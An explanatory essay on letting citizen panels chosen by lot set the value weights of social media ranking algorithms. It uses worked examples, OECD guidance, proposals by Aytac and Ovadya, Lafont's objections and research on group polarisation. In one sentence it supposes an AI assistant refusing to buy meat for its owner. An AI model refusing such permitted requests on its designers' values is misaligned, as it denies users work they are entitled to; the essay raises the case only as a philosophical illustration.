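# Using citizen panels to set the values of content-ranking AI, and the risk of capture by majorities

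## How feeds rank posts, and what a mini-public is

A ranking system, or recommender system, is software that scores items of content and puts them in order for each user. Social networks, video services and news apps depend on one because they hold far more posts than anyone could look through. The system's operator, usually a company, controls its settings, which favour some values over others. A feed tuned to hold attention shows different posts from one tuned to inform. Operators, users and people who never open the app can reasonably disagree about which is better.

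One proposal is to settle such disagreements with a mini-public, a group of people chosen wholly or partly by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it, and then advise or decide. Governments have convened hundreds of these groups, on matters from climate change to infrastructure spending. Using them to set a feed's values is much newer, but it has an old problem, which is that a group deciding by majority vote can override a minority of members who have the most at stake.

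### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Most large ranking systems follow the same few steps, described in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), some of whose co-authors work on such systems in industry. Moderators and software first remove items that break the operator's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter picks out candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand from a pool that may contain billions. A slower model then produces signals for each candidate. Signals are numbers that summarise something about the post, the user or their likely interaction, such as the credibility of the post's source or the chance that the user will share it. The system combines the signals into a single score and sorts the candidates by it. Many systems then adjust the results so that one author or topic does not fill the screen.

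The combining step is typically some form of weighted sum. If post *i* has signals $s_1$ to $s_n$, and the operator has set weights $w_1$ to $w_n$, then

$$\text{score}(i) = w_1 s_1(i) + w_2 s_2(i) + \dots + w_n s_n(i)$$

Suppose a feed has three candidate posts about a local hospital. A is an angry rumour, B is a careful report and C is a chatty summary. The system has predicted how strongly a user will engage with each post and rated each post's reliability, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

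| Post | Engagement | Reliability | Score with weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

With a weight of 0.8 on engagement and 0.2 on reliability, the user sees post A, then C, then B. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the order is B, C, A. Changing only the weights moves the rumour, post A, from the top of the screen to the bottom.

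If engagement has weight *w* and reliability has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are 0.2 + 0.7*w* for A, 0.8 − 0.3*w* for B and 0.5 + 0.1*w* for C. B leads when *w* is below 0.6, and A leads when it is above. Raising *w* from 0.59 to 0.61 therefore changes which post comes first, but raising it from 0.65 to 0.9 does not. C never leads at any *w*. A group that wanted C on top would have to change the formula, for instance by placing every post with reliability under 0.5 last and ordering the rest by engagement, which gives C, B, A.

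Real formulas have many more terms. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X, formerly Twitter, published its working weights on 13 August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that code, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post and viewer. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of that action, not by counts of past likes and reports. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1-in-5,000 chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.047, so even a tiny chance of a report cancels nearly all the benefit of a fairly likely like. The formula then applies further multipliers to the sum. A post from an account the viewer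 does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%.

The operator can change any of this when it wants to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, on Twitter's 2023 code release, noted that platforms in general tweak their weights often. Mick (2026), in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight on "not interested" as it went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, in four steps. But only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so an outsider can learn very little from a single published weight. Mick gives the weight on a like as 0.708, and if the blogger's August figure of 0.5 is right, the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to about 79.

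### The values inside the weights

A ranking model predicts facts, such as whether a user will reply to a post, and its predictions can be right or wrong. Deciding how much a reply should count toward the post's rank is a value judgment, which more data will not settle.

Engagement is hard to call a neutral basis for ranking, though operators sometimes present it as one on the grounds that it only gives people what they respond to. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of using a service, such as clicks, shares and viewing time, that people take as a sign of value. It is an imperfect sign, because people reply to posts that annoy them and the system counts those replies as interest. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and then looked at two feeds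 for each user, one from accounts the user had chosen to follow and one picked by the algorithm. Posts that conflicted with the user's stated values were more likely to appear in the algorithm's feed. The study covers only one platform, and survey answers are not conclusive evidence of what people want.

Facebook has faced this trade-off at least twice. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023) recount in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* that a change meant to promote conversation between friends increased the spread of misinformation. The company also tried ranking posts that users considered "bad for the world" lower, but cancelled the change because people used Facebook less. The company's own employees weighed time on the site against harmful posts. According to Stray and colleagues, it is ordinary practice for teams inside the company to negotiate over whether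 the gain is worth the loss when a change improves one measure and lowers another.

The same problem arises earlier, when the operator chooses which signals to use and how to measure them. An operator might get reliability scores from paid raters, surveys of users or professional editors. Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, asks its editors to rate each story for importance and public service value. Each method will score some posts differently. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a system that demotes likely disinformation may also demote content that part of the population trusts and wants. Those people would dispute post A's reliability score of 0.2 itself.

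Stray and colleagues group the values at stake under usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, and safety. They built their list from earlier compilations and from consulting about forty members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of companies and civil society groups, and they do not offer it as universal. These are the main tensions that come out of it:

- Free expression against safety: if users may say anything they like, other users may feel threatened.
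- Usefulness against privacy: a system that guesses that someone has a disease could point them to early help, but only by inferring something they never told it.
- Control against well-being: a user with an eating disorder may ask for the dieting videos that make it worse.
- Short-term against long-term benefit: entertainment satisfies now, while informative content may do more good later.
- Individual against society: what each person enjoys may add up to a badly informed public.
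- Popularity against fair exposure: lesser-known artists need some share of attention to make it worth staying on a service at all.

Better information would not remove most of these conflicts, because the parties want different things. An operator needs people to come back, and according to Bernstein and colleagues it tests changes against measures such as the number of daily active users. Users want a useful feed and some say over what is in it. Creators want an audience and fair treatment against other creators. Ranking also affects people who do not use the service. A recommendation can send crowds to a once little-known place whose residents did not ask for them. In a much more serious case, Myanmar's military used social media to spread hate speech and disinformation against the Rohingya minority, which could harm Rohingya people who had no account. In the example above, the hospital's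 staff and patients have an interest in where post A is ranked even if they never see the feed. The affected public, meaning everyone whose interests the ranking affects, is always larger than the user base.

### What happens in a mini-public

The standard reference on the method is *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It draws on 289 cases between 1986 and October 2019. To be included, a process had to involve real deliberation, a randomly selected and broadly representative group, and a commitment by decision makers to respond to its recommendations.

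The process begins with a question, which the OECD says should be neutral and in plain language. Organisers then select the panel by lottery, or sortition. They usually invite a large random sample of people, and from those who accept they draw a panel that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. This second draw, called stratified selection, corrects for some kinds of people accepting more readily than others, but only on the traits the organisers chose. Because people can't join unless they are drawn, an interest group cannot easily fill the panel with its supporters.

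The members then learn about the question by reading briefing material and by hearing and questioning experts and advocates, some of whom they should be able to choose themselves. Next they discuss it, generally in small groups, with a facilitator whose job is to keep the talk on the question and see that everyone gets a turn. The OECD sums up the aim as finding out "what can we strongly agree on?" Finally, the members decide by agreement or by a vote, and the voting rule can change the result. Uptake is what the operator or government does with that decision.

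A panel on the hospital posts might spend its learning time comparing the same feed under different weights and hearing from a creator, an engineer and a nurse. It might decide on a pair of numbers, but more likely it would agree on a sentence such as "reliability should outweigh popularity on health", which engineers would have to translate into a ranking.

The OECD considers mini-publics well suited to dilemmas about values and complex problems with trade-offs, and poorly suited to urgent decisions and questions with only two answers. Choosing a feed's ranking weights fits the first description well, but deciding how to handle a rumour that is already spreading is too urgent for a panel. The OECD's guidance may fit companies less well, because its cases come from public decision making, where officials who ignore a panel may have to explain themselves to voters. Companies face different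 pressures, from users and shareholders.

### Juries, assemblies, polls and their rivals

The OECD distinguishes twelve models. This table compares the three that matter most here with simpler ways of finding out what people want from a feed. The sizes and lengths are typical, and individual cases vary a good deal.

| Method | Who takes part | Learning and discussion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | A few dozen people, by lot | A few days | Joint recommendations, usually on a narrow question |
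| Citizens' assembly | Around a hundred people, by lot | Several weekends over some months | Joint recommendations on a broad question, often long and detailed |
| Deliberative Poll | A few hundred people, by random sample | Often a single weekend | Each member's answers to one questionnaire, before and after |
| Survey | A sample, often large | None | A snapshot of existing opinion |
| User vote | Any user who chooses to vote | Whatever voters do for themselves | A count that applies to everyone |
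| Personal feed controls | Each user separately | None | A different feed for each user |

The OECD classifies juries and assemblies under "informed citizen recommendations" and the Deliberative Poll under "citizen opinion". A jury could recommend weights of 0.4 and 0.6 to the operator. A Deliberative Poll might show that the average member wanted a reliability weight of 0.35 on Friday and 0.5 on Sunday. That result is informative and doesn't require members to compromise, but the operator still has to choose the weight.

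A survey reaches a fair cross-section of people, but they may never have thought about ranking weights. A user vote reaches more people, but only those who use the service and care enough to vote. The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, describes a trilemma that the OECD has also adopted: political equality, mass participation and meaningful deliberation are all desirable, but securing two tends to undermine the third. Mass votes lack deliberation, discussions among self-selected people lack equality, and mini-publics lack mass participation. Nearly everyone affected by a mini-public's decision will therefore have had no part in it, and whether they still have reason to accept it is a serious question for the whole idea.

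Personal controls partly remove the need for users to agree on values, because people can set their own weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports controlled experiments with 141 and 250 participants, in which people used sliders for different values to build feeds that reflected their own. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) describe MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that has separate sliders for "engaging" and "constructive" posts and more than 60,000 daily users. But somebody must still choose where the sliders start, and DiResta and Kramer acknowledge that default settings carry "tremendous power". Stray and colleagues add that users can fail to notice even large effects of working controls, while fake ones may leave them more satisfied. Most importantly, users cannot control what appears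 in other people's feeds. Personal controls can settle differences of taste, but the sliders' starting positions and any limits on their range seem a better subject for a panel, because they affect other people too.

### Majority capture, organiser capture and losing a vote

Majority capture happens when a majority in the panel gets its way through numbers or social pressure, and the result harms a minority's important interests. Both conditions are necessary because somebody loses in any vote that is not unanimous.

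Suppose a lottery selects a panel of 100 that mirrors the population exactly, in a country where 4% of people belong to a religious minority. That minority gets four seats. The panel votes 55 to 45 to set the engagement weight at 0.4, when the losing side wanted 0.5. The 45 have lost a fair vote, and they give up only a somewhat livelier feed. Next the panel considers a signal that would push down posts threatening the religious minority. The other 96 members rarely see such posts and worry that the signal will catch harmless jokes, so they vote it down. Or perhaps there is no vote, because the four raised the matter once, met some impatience and let it drop. Either way, the majority has prevailed and a small group is less safe. This is majority capture, although nobody broke a rule and quite possibly nobody meant any harm. Accurate representation did not prevent it, because a group that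 makes up 4% of the population gets only 4% of the seats.

The word "weighty" is hard to apply. Freedom from threats clearly qualifies and a taste for livelier posts clearly does not, but much lies in between, such as a small creator's income or a religious group's wish not to see blasphemy. People who dislike a result will be tempted to call it capture, and if every strong preference counted as weighty, any minority could veto anything. No formula settles what counts, so people have to argue it case by case, preferably before the vote.

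In organiser capture, the body that commissions the panel steers its result from outside, through the question, the experts, the options or the way it uses the verdict. The hospital example shows how little pressure this requires. Suppose the operator invites the panel to choose any engagement weight between 0.65 and 0.9. Post A leads at every weight above 0.6, so it will come first whatever the members choose, even if they deliberate honestly for days and vote without pressuring one another. Only someone who had worked out the crossing point would notice that the permitted range had already decided which post came first.

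Several of the OECD's good practice principles address this danger. Under them, organisers should publish the briefing documents and the selection method, disclose who is paying, give members the final say over the wording of their recommendations, and commit in public to responding. These principles are only recommendations, so an operator that runs its own panel can ignore any it finds inconvenient. They would do little for the four members in the earlier case, just as a voting rule that protects minorities would not stop an operator from rigging the choice of weights. The two kinds of capture can also work together. An operator that wants a livelier feed, and expects most people to prefer one, can put the question to a majority vote without rigging the options.

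## The political arguments over letting a panel drawn by lot decide

The case for giving ranking decisions to a panel starts from three premises: reasonable people disagree about the trade-offs, ranking shapes public opinion, and whoever holds that power owes the people under it a justification they could accept. Someone could agree with all three and still prefer to leave the decision with the company, a legislature or the users themselves, so the argument must also show why a panel drawn by lot is better than those alternatives.

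### Why private control needs a justification

Designers of algorithms cannot satisfy every rival idea of fairness at once. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong (2020) therefore treats the choice among them as political and wants public deliberation to settle it. Wong's framework, "accountability for reasonableness", comes from health care, where a service that cannot pay for every treatment publishes its reasons for refusing some and hears appeals.

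Publishing reasons does not end the disagreement, as Binns explained in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017). Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan, and the bank explains how it built the software and why it trusts the method. The applicant may still think it unfair to judge her by how other borrowers behaved. Letting the bank's standards decide would make accountability a formality, while letting the applicant's decide would allow one objector to defeat even a careful system. Binns proposes settling such disputes by public reason, the principle that rules must rest on grounds that all reasonable people in a society could accept, rather than on one group's religious or moral doctrine.

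Public reason would rule out some ways of ranking the hospital posts, such as favouring one religion's clinics, but it would not determine the exact weights. Anyone could accept both "people should see what interests them" and "people need reliable health information" as reasons, and the two support different weights. Binns adds that private companies may rightly face looser demands than elected governments. Public reason therefore narrows the options, but a procedure is still needed to choose among them.

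The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen supply the standard for that procedure. Habermas held that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in reasoned discussion. Cohen similarly called a decision legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. Both tests depend on what people *could* accept, so neither requires a unanimous vote.

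In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac argues at length for the premise about public opinion. A ranking affects which issues people notice and which speakers they see, and a political movement that few people see will struggle to recruit. It also puts pressure on newsrooms. Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of news sites' outside traffic in 2017, and publishers lost much of their visibility in 2016 when Facebook moved posts from friends and family above theirs. Those figures are old, and Aytac acknowledges that journalists often still follow their own principles.

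The complaint is that a few executives choose which idea of political equality a feed follows. A feed can show opinions in proportion to how many people already hold them, or it can give unpopular opinions a real chance to win people over. Small groups do much better under the second, but reasonable people could defend either. The argument does not depend on the direction of a feed's political effect. Aytac cites research in which Twitter's personalisation helped right-wing parties at least as much as left-wing ones, and experiments in which YouTube's recommendations reduced partisan bias.

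### Whether a democratic decision would be better justified

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, doubt that these premises lead to democracy as easily as its supporters think. They write about AI systems in general, and compare letting the affected people set a system's values with leaving the job to ethics experts. Nobody can prove which values are correct, so experts cannot justify a setting simply by showing that it is right. Supporters of democracy hope that a fair process can justify it instead.

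Some arguments for letting a panel decide are based on results. One is that people may know their own interests better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum want this shown against the best version of expert control, and they want an explanation for cases where voters seem to have harmed themselves. Another argument is that a large group may be more accurate. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. With 51 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. But panel members talk to one another for days, so their judgements are not independent. A committee of 51 ethicists could also appeal to the same theorem. Finally, the theorem assumes that the question has a right answer, while the case for democracy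 began from doubt about whether it has one.

Other supporters say that imposing values on people is wrong whatever the results. For example, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat imposes its designers' values on its owner. Steingrüber and Baum say this argument favours democracy over experts only if supporters can show that a system's values can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that expert control could neither prevent nor justify it. They find difficulties at every step. A vote needs rules, and people may reasonably reject those rules, so the process must itself be justified before it can justify coercion. The principles everybody can accept may also be too vague to regulate anything. People might all agree that "reliability matters on health" because it leaves open how much weight reliability should get.

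Experts have a possible justification of their own. They could give each moral theory a weight according to how likely it is to be correct, score every option under every theory, and pick the option with the highest total. But this is a weighted sum, like the ranking formula, and somebody would have to set its weights too, so it does not seem to avoid the problem.

The objection about choice is more damaging. The owner of the assistant can use a different one or walk to the shop, so nobody has coerced them. A user who dislikes a feed can leave it too, though they may lose touch with friends. But the hospital's nurses cannot escape the rumour by closing their accounts, because it reaches them through what their patients believe. This is closer to what a factory does to its neighbours when it pollutes a river, so "coercion" may be the wrong word for it. The usual remedy for pollution is regulation,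 so anyone who wants a panel has to explain why regulation would not be enough.

### Regulators, markets and the operator's own judgement

The EU's Digital Services Act is a leading example of regulation. As adopted in 2022, it requires all but small platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Every year they must pay for an independent audit and assess the risks their systems create, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

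These rules leave the weights to the company. An operator could keep an engagement weight of 0.8 on the hospital posts if it disclosed the main parameters, offered the other feed, and satisfied the Commission that it had addressed the public health risk. The Act holds the operator accountable for its trade-offs but does not specify who should make them. Binns gives a reason to want more than legislation, arguing that lawmakers cannot foresee how each system will develop and that making a company account for a particular system forces it to spell out its goals.

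A legislature could go further and set the weights itself. Aytac objects that politicians depend on the public debate they would then control, and compares this to a defendant choosing the jury. The objection is strong against a minister who can decide which news ranks higher, but much weaker against the rules just described. Governments may also lack the legal power to act. The Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*, which presents a proposal by the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya, points out that constitutions can stop governments from regulating speech.

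A market in ranking algorithms would avoid putting anyone in charge. Users could pick an algorithm as they pick an app, and the sliders on MySky already let Bluesky users do something similar. Aytac accepts that this would spread power but fears that it would break up a shared public debate. Aytac has a similar objection to splitting up the companies, since much of the value of a large network is that everyone is on it. The Belfer Center paper adds that few people change their settings, and that those most at risk of extremism often seek out content that feeds it. A market might prove less divisive than Aytac expects, but it would still give the nurses no control over other people's feeds.

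The remaining option is to let the operator decide. The company understands its software, can respond to a crisis within hours, and loses money if people leave. Under the doctrine of shareholder primacy, it also exists to make money for its owners, and a citizens' body with power over its main product would interfere with that. Aytac replies that scholars of company law disagree about the doctrine, and that on a rival theory corporations owe their existence to government authorisation and should serve public purposes. The company's speed and expertise are better reasons for letting it carry out a policy than for letting it choose one.

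### Aytac's citizen boards

Aytac instead proposes a Citizen Board of Governance for each of the five largest platform companies, with authority over the algorithms that sort and recommend content. Legislation in each country would create the boards and make them part of the companies' governance, so that they could act before a ranking changed instead of only complaining afterwards.

Each board would have 51 citizens, chosen by stratified lottery for three-year terms. Service would be voluntary but well paid, so that people without money could afford to accept. A third of the seats would turn over every year, so experienced members could teach new ones, who would depend less on expert advisers. Aytac concedes that 51 people are too few to represent a country accurately, but thinks a larger board would struggle to do its work, and notes that the five boards together would make a better sample.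 But that larger sample is of limited use, because each company would answer to its own board.

Ten experts would run the lottery, train the members and answer their questions. Each of the country's ten biggest political parties would name one, from people with an advanced degree and research experience or a relevant career in industry or civil society. Aytac wants the parties to choose the experts so that no single political camp controls the advice. This is slightly awkward in a plan meant to keep politicians away from the feed, although the experts would have no vote.

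The board could freeze an algorithm already in use, veto a new one, or commission a replacement. Members would describe the effects they wanted in measurable terms, choose a university, research institute or company team to write the code, and supervise the work. The company would have to cooperate and would share the cost with the public. On the hospital posts, a board might suspend the engagement-heavy formula, order one that kept unreliable health stories out of the top few places, and then check whether it did.

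Members could test expert advice by calling adversarial hearings, in which rival experts challenge one another's claims in front of the board. A layperson who can't check a technical claim can often still see which side fails to answer a question. One hearing in each term would be compulsory and would help set the agenda. Campaign groups with enough signatures could send representatives to it, and the board would have to relate its agenda to what it heard. Aytac gives the example of feminist groups that accused Google of making abortion services hard to find.

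The board would also have to explain publicly why an algorithm mattered to democratic debate. Administrative courts would settle disputes about this between the board and the company. Constitutional courts would hear claims that a decision discriminated against a protected group or unacceptably restricted free speech. Judges could not overturn a decision merely because they thought it was bad for democracy.

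Aytac deliberately leaves the boards' internal workings open, including the voting rule, so that people who favour consensus and people who favour open conflict can both adapt the design. The voting rule matters a great deal for minorities. The religious minority from the earlier example, at 4% of the population, would have about two of the 51 seats. If the lottery did not stratify by religion, the minority would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of getting no seats.

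The two members would need 24 allies to get their signal against threatening posts adopted under simple majority rule, and 32 under a two-thirds rule. Unanimity would let them block any new algorithm that endangered them, but it would also let any other member block their signal, leaving the company's existing ranking in place. Raising the threshold protects people who are content with the current feed, but this minority wants to change it.

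The courts might not help either, because a judge might not count the board's decision not to act as discrimination. The compulsory hearing looks more promising, since the group could be heard even with no seat on the board. Its value would depend on how many signatures the rules required, because a number that a national campaign could collect in a day might be out of reach for a small community. Even after the hearing, the board could still vote the signal down. The discussion might also go against the two members before any vote, since Cass Sunstein, Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders have all argued that deliberation can favour those who are already numerous or confident.

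### Ovadya's platform assembly

Ovadya's platform assembly needs no new law. In the Belfer Center's worked example, Facebook gives a fixed sum to an independent organisation to run an assembly on which political advertisements the site should allow in the United States. The organisation invites Facebook's American users, and possibly affected non-users, to enter a lottery for about 100 paid places. The assembly then follows the usual steps. Facebook's staff and others make their case in hearings the public can watch, and the members finish by voting on each proposal. The process could take less than three months.

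Before the assembly starts, the company says what it will do with the result. It might promise to obey any proposal that wins more than 70% of the vote, to explain in detail why it rejects any that wins more than 50%, or both. The assembly is therefore advisory unless the company chooses to bind itself. If the panel in the earlier example voted 55 to 45 for a lower engagement weight, a company that had made both promises could refuse, but it would have to explain why in detail.

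In an assembly of 100, a 70% threshold lets a group block a proposal only if it has at least 30 votes, so it gives little protection to the religious minority, which has four. To make its signal bind the company, the minority would have to win over 67 other members. The threshold mainly limits what the company has to do.

The design's greater weakness is that it allows organiser capture, because the company decides whether to hold an assembly, what to ask it and how far to obey it. The company could ask an assembly about political advertising but never about the weight given to engagement, which probably matters more to its income. Aytac's boards could set their own agenda and overrule the company, but a legislature would first have to create them over the objections of some of the world's richest firms. Ovadya's assembly is far easier to try, and Meta, which owns Facebook, has since run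 broadly similar forums.

### Lafont's objection and the replies

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving mini-publics the last word because nearly all citizens take no part in them. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argued that supporters of mini-publics make two claims that undermine each other: that deliberation filters out ignorance and prejudice, and that the lottery makes the panel a mirror of the people.

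If the aim is better decisions, there is no special reason for the panel to mirror the population. Experts might do better, and so might a panel that left out biased citizens, as courts try to do when they select a jury. If the panel is meant to resemble the population, its members become less like everyone else with each day they spend learning. On a divisive question, the panel also contains a majority and a minority, as the country does, and someone outside the panel has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does.

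Accepting the panel's verdict on trust is then blind deference, in the narrow sense Lafont (2020) gave the phrase in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*. Deference is blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with the same information, as when a voter chooses a candidate by tossing a coin. Ignorance of the subject does not make deference blind, since someone who knows nothing about ranking can sensibly follow the advice of a patients' group whose aims she shares.

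In the same exchange, the political philosopher Robert Goodin replied by citing a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way more often than any other rule would, so a person could accept it without deferring blindly. Lafont grants this but adds that people care less about how often they win than about what is at stake when they lose. The religious minority might win on dozens of minor settings and lose on the one that would protect it from threats. On Lafont's reading, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge suggested that deference is not blind if citizens authorise a body and can withdraw its authority. Lafont answers that people who could dismiss a dictator would still live under a dictatorship until they did so.

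Survey evidence gives the panels some support. Lafont discusses a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, in which people were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision when they saw its members as like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for whether people liked the decision. People also wanted the assembly to include enough members who shared whichever trait mattered to the issue. Two seats out of 51 may not feel like enough. Lafont's more basic response is that people's willingness to accept a decision does not prove it is legitimate.

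Aytac's reply is the most relevant to feeds. Lafont was thinking mainly of laws, over which voters have some control through elections. Nobody elects the people who set a feed's weights. The public already defers to them without any reason to expect that it would agree with their choices, so a citizen board would take power from the company rather than from voters. This is a good argument that a board would improve on the current system, but it does not show that the board's decisions would be legitimate in Lafont's sense, or that a board with the last word is better than one whose proposals go to a parliament or a public vote.

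Defenders of binding panels also accuse Lafont of a double standard, because she supports courts that can overrule elected majorities. Lafont defends courts by arguing that questions of basic rights should not depend on how many people support each side, and that courts give the losing side reasons it can use to reopen the argument later. Part of that defence would apply to Aytac's boards, which would have to justify themselves in public and could face review by a judge, but it would apply much less well to a panel that announced only a pair of numbers.

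Lafont would prefer minorities to use panels as evidence. If a representative group learned about threatening posts and came to share the religious minority's view, the minority could show the wider public that informed people had changed their minds. That is more persuasive than insisting that the majority is wrong, but it works only if the panel can be persuaded and the operator responds to public pressure.

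### Who counts as the affected public

Lafont's test is whether the people subject to a decision could regard it as their own, but it is hard to say who those people are when a platform has users in nearly every country. Political theorists distinguish the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, from the all-subjected principle, that the say belongs to those who must live under the rule. Lafont thinks we need both, because justice requires us to regulate fairly our dealings with everyone we cannot avoid affecting, and democracy requires that those subject to the regulations have a voice in making them.

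Being affected is a poor test for deciding whom to exclude. Lafont points out that if only those directly affected could object to a law that imprisons gay people, foreigners would have no say against it, and the most vulnerable would probably lose protection. A feed further blurs the distinction between being subject to a decision and being affected by it. Users are subject to the feed's ranking, but the residents of a village it suddenly makes popular are only affected by it and may have more to lose.

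Aytac favors national boards that represent the whole population, including non-users, arguing that all citizens have a comparable interest in healthy public debate. This works fairly well if the company can run a separate ranking for each country. But if it uses one formula everywhere, two boards could give it contradictory orders, or the board in its home country could end up deciding for the world.

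Who can sit on a national board also depends on whom the country accepts as a citizen. Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya, so a lottery among its citizens would have excluded most of the people the military's posts endangered. The majority would have captured the panel before it met, through the list from which organisers drew names.

A global assembly would avoid that exclusion, but if it had 100 seats allocated in proportion to world population, Myanmar would have less than one. The Belfer Center paper treats global assemblies as the ideal for global policies but recommends starting with one country and one main language. It also warns that people living under authoritarian governments may not be able to take part safely. Language differences alone probably wouldn't rule out a global assembly, since the European Commission already convenes panels with members from every EU country.

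An assembly could instead give more seats to the groups with the most at stake. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the public at large, but accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others' at particular stages of a system's development. They suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could set those weights. But someone would have to choose the council's members, and the Rohingya would need a seat on it before it decided how many assembly seats they should get.

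## Arguments about how majorities take over deliberation

Giving a minority extra seats would not be enough to protect it, because the majority can still prevail in several ways once the panel meets. The majority can outvote the minority, or its members can argue one another into a harsher position than they held on arrival. Minority members may also fall silent, or speak in a way that the others do not recognise as argument. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

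Suppose a feed lowers the rank of any post that an automated classifier marks as hostile. The classifier wrongly marks 5% of harmless posts in the country's standard language and 20% of harmless posts in a minority dialect, because it misclassifies the dialect's ordinary teasing as abuse. A panel of 100 must set the strength of the penalty, from 0 for none to 10 for hiding the post. The current setting is 6. Eight members speak the dialect, which matches their share of the population, and they want about 2. The other 92 want 6.5 on average, and they have good reasons, since most of the posts that lose rank are abusive. The engineers can't reliably detect the dialect, so the same setting has to apply to everyone.

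A small group loses through numbers alone only when most of the others agree with each other. If the 92 broadly agree, the eight lose the vote, like the religious minority in the earlier example. But if the 92 divide 48 to 44 over whether to raise the penalty, the eight decide the outcome.

### How discussion hardens a majority

The legal scholar Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, gave reasons to expect that discussion will strengthen such blocs, although supporters of deliberation hope it will break them up. In group polarisation, members of a group that already leans one way end their discussion leaning further in that direction.

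J. A. F. Stoner found an early version of the effect in the 1960s. Stoner gave management students twelve problems about risk, such as how sound a new company should be before someone leaves a secure job to join it. The students answered alone, agreed on a group answer, and then gave their private opinions again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their typical member had. In private, 39% of the students had moved towards risk, 16% towards caution, and the rest had not changed. Later experiments produced shifts towards caution on other problems, so groups tend to move further towards whichever side they started on.

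One explanation is that the majority brings more arguments to the discussion. Suppose ten panel members each have one argument that nobody else has thought of, seven for a stronger penalty and three for a weaker one. A member who leaned towards a stronger penalty hears six new arguments for it and three against. A member who leaned the other way hears seven new arguments for it and two against. Both have reason to move towards a stronger penalty, even if everyone is honest and listens carefully.

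The other main explanation is social comparison. A member who thinks he is tougher on abuse than most people may arrive wanting a penalty of 7. When he finds that several others want 7 or 8, he moves to 8 to stay tougher than most. This differs from conformity, which would pull people towards the group's average. In experiments where people learned one another's positions without discussing them, they shifted about half as much as they did after discussion. Sunstein notes that this does not prove the theory, because people may also treat others' opinions as evidence. In a shorter essay, *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, he adds that people grow more confident when others agree with them, and that confident people tend to take more extreme positions.

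Some positions are also easier to defend aloud. Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman studied mock juries deciding how much a company should pay as punishment. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had chosen beforehand. It was apparently easier to argue for a high award than for a low one. A panel discussing hostile posts may have the same bias, since "we must protect people from abuse" is more stirring than "the classifier makes mistakes". If so, the penalty for them would tend to rise even in groups that began evenly divided.

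A panel chosen by lot is more varied than Stoner's groups, which should weaken polarisation. In one experiment, researchers put three people from one extreme together with three from the other, and the groups moved towards the middle. They moved least on familiar public controversies, where people had probably heard the arguments already. But a panel that is diverse in age, income and politics may be nearly uniform in how well the classifier reads its members' posts. The classifier rarely misreads the posts of the 92, so few of them will arrive with an argument about its mistakes.

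A more extreme view may be the better one, and Sunstein points out that polarisation probably helped the movement against slavery. But supporters of panels face the difficulty that a shift caused by a skewed set of arguments, or by a wish to look tough, gives no reason to trust the new position more than the old one.

### Why members who are few fall silent

The argument pool would be less lopsided if the eight dialect speakers said what they knew. Sunstein uses Solomon Asch's experiments to explain why they might not. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, a task on which they normally made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room, all working with Asch, gave the same wrong answer, people agreed with it 36.8% of the time. Three people giving the wrong answer had nearly as much effect as a larger group. But if one other person answered correctly, errors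 fell by three-quarters, and people also made far fewer errors when they could answer in private. Nobody in these experiments gave reasons, so a real discussion might produce less conformity. But choosing a penalty is much harder than matching lines, so a lone member has more cause to doubt her judgement.

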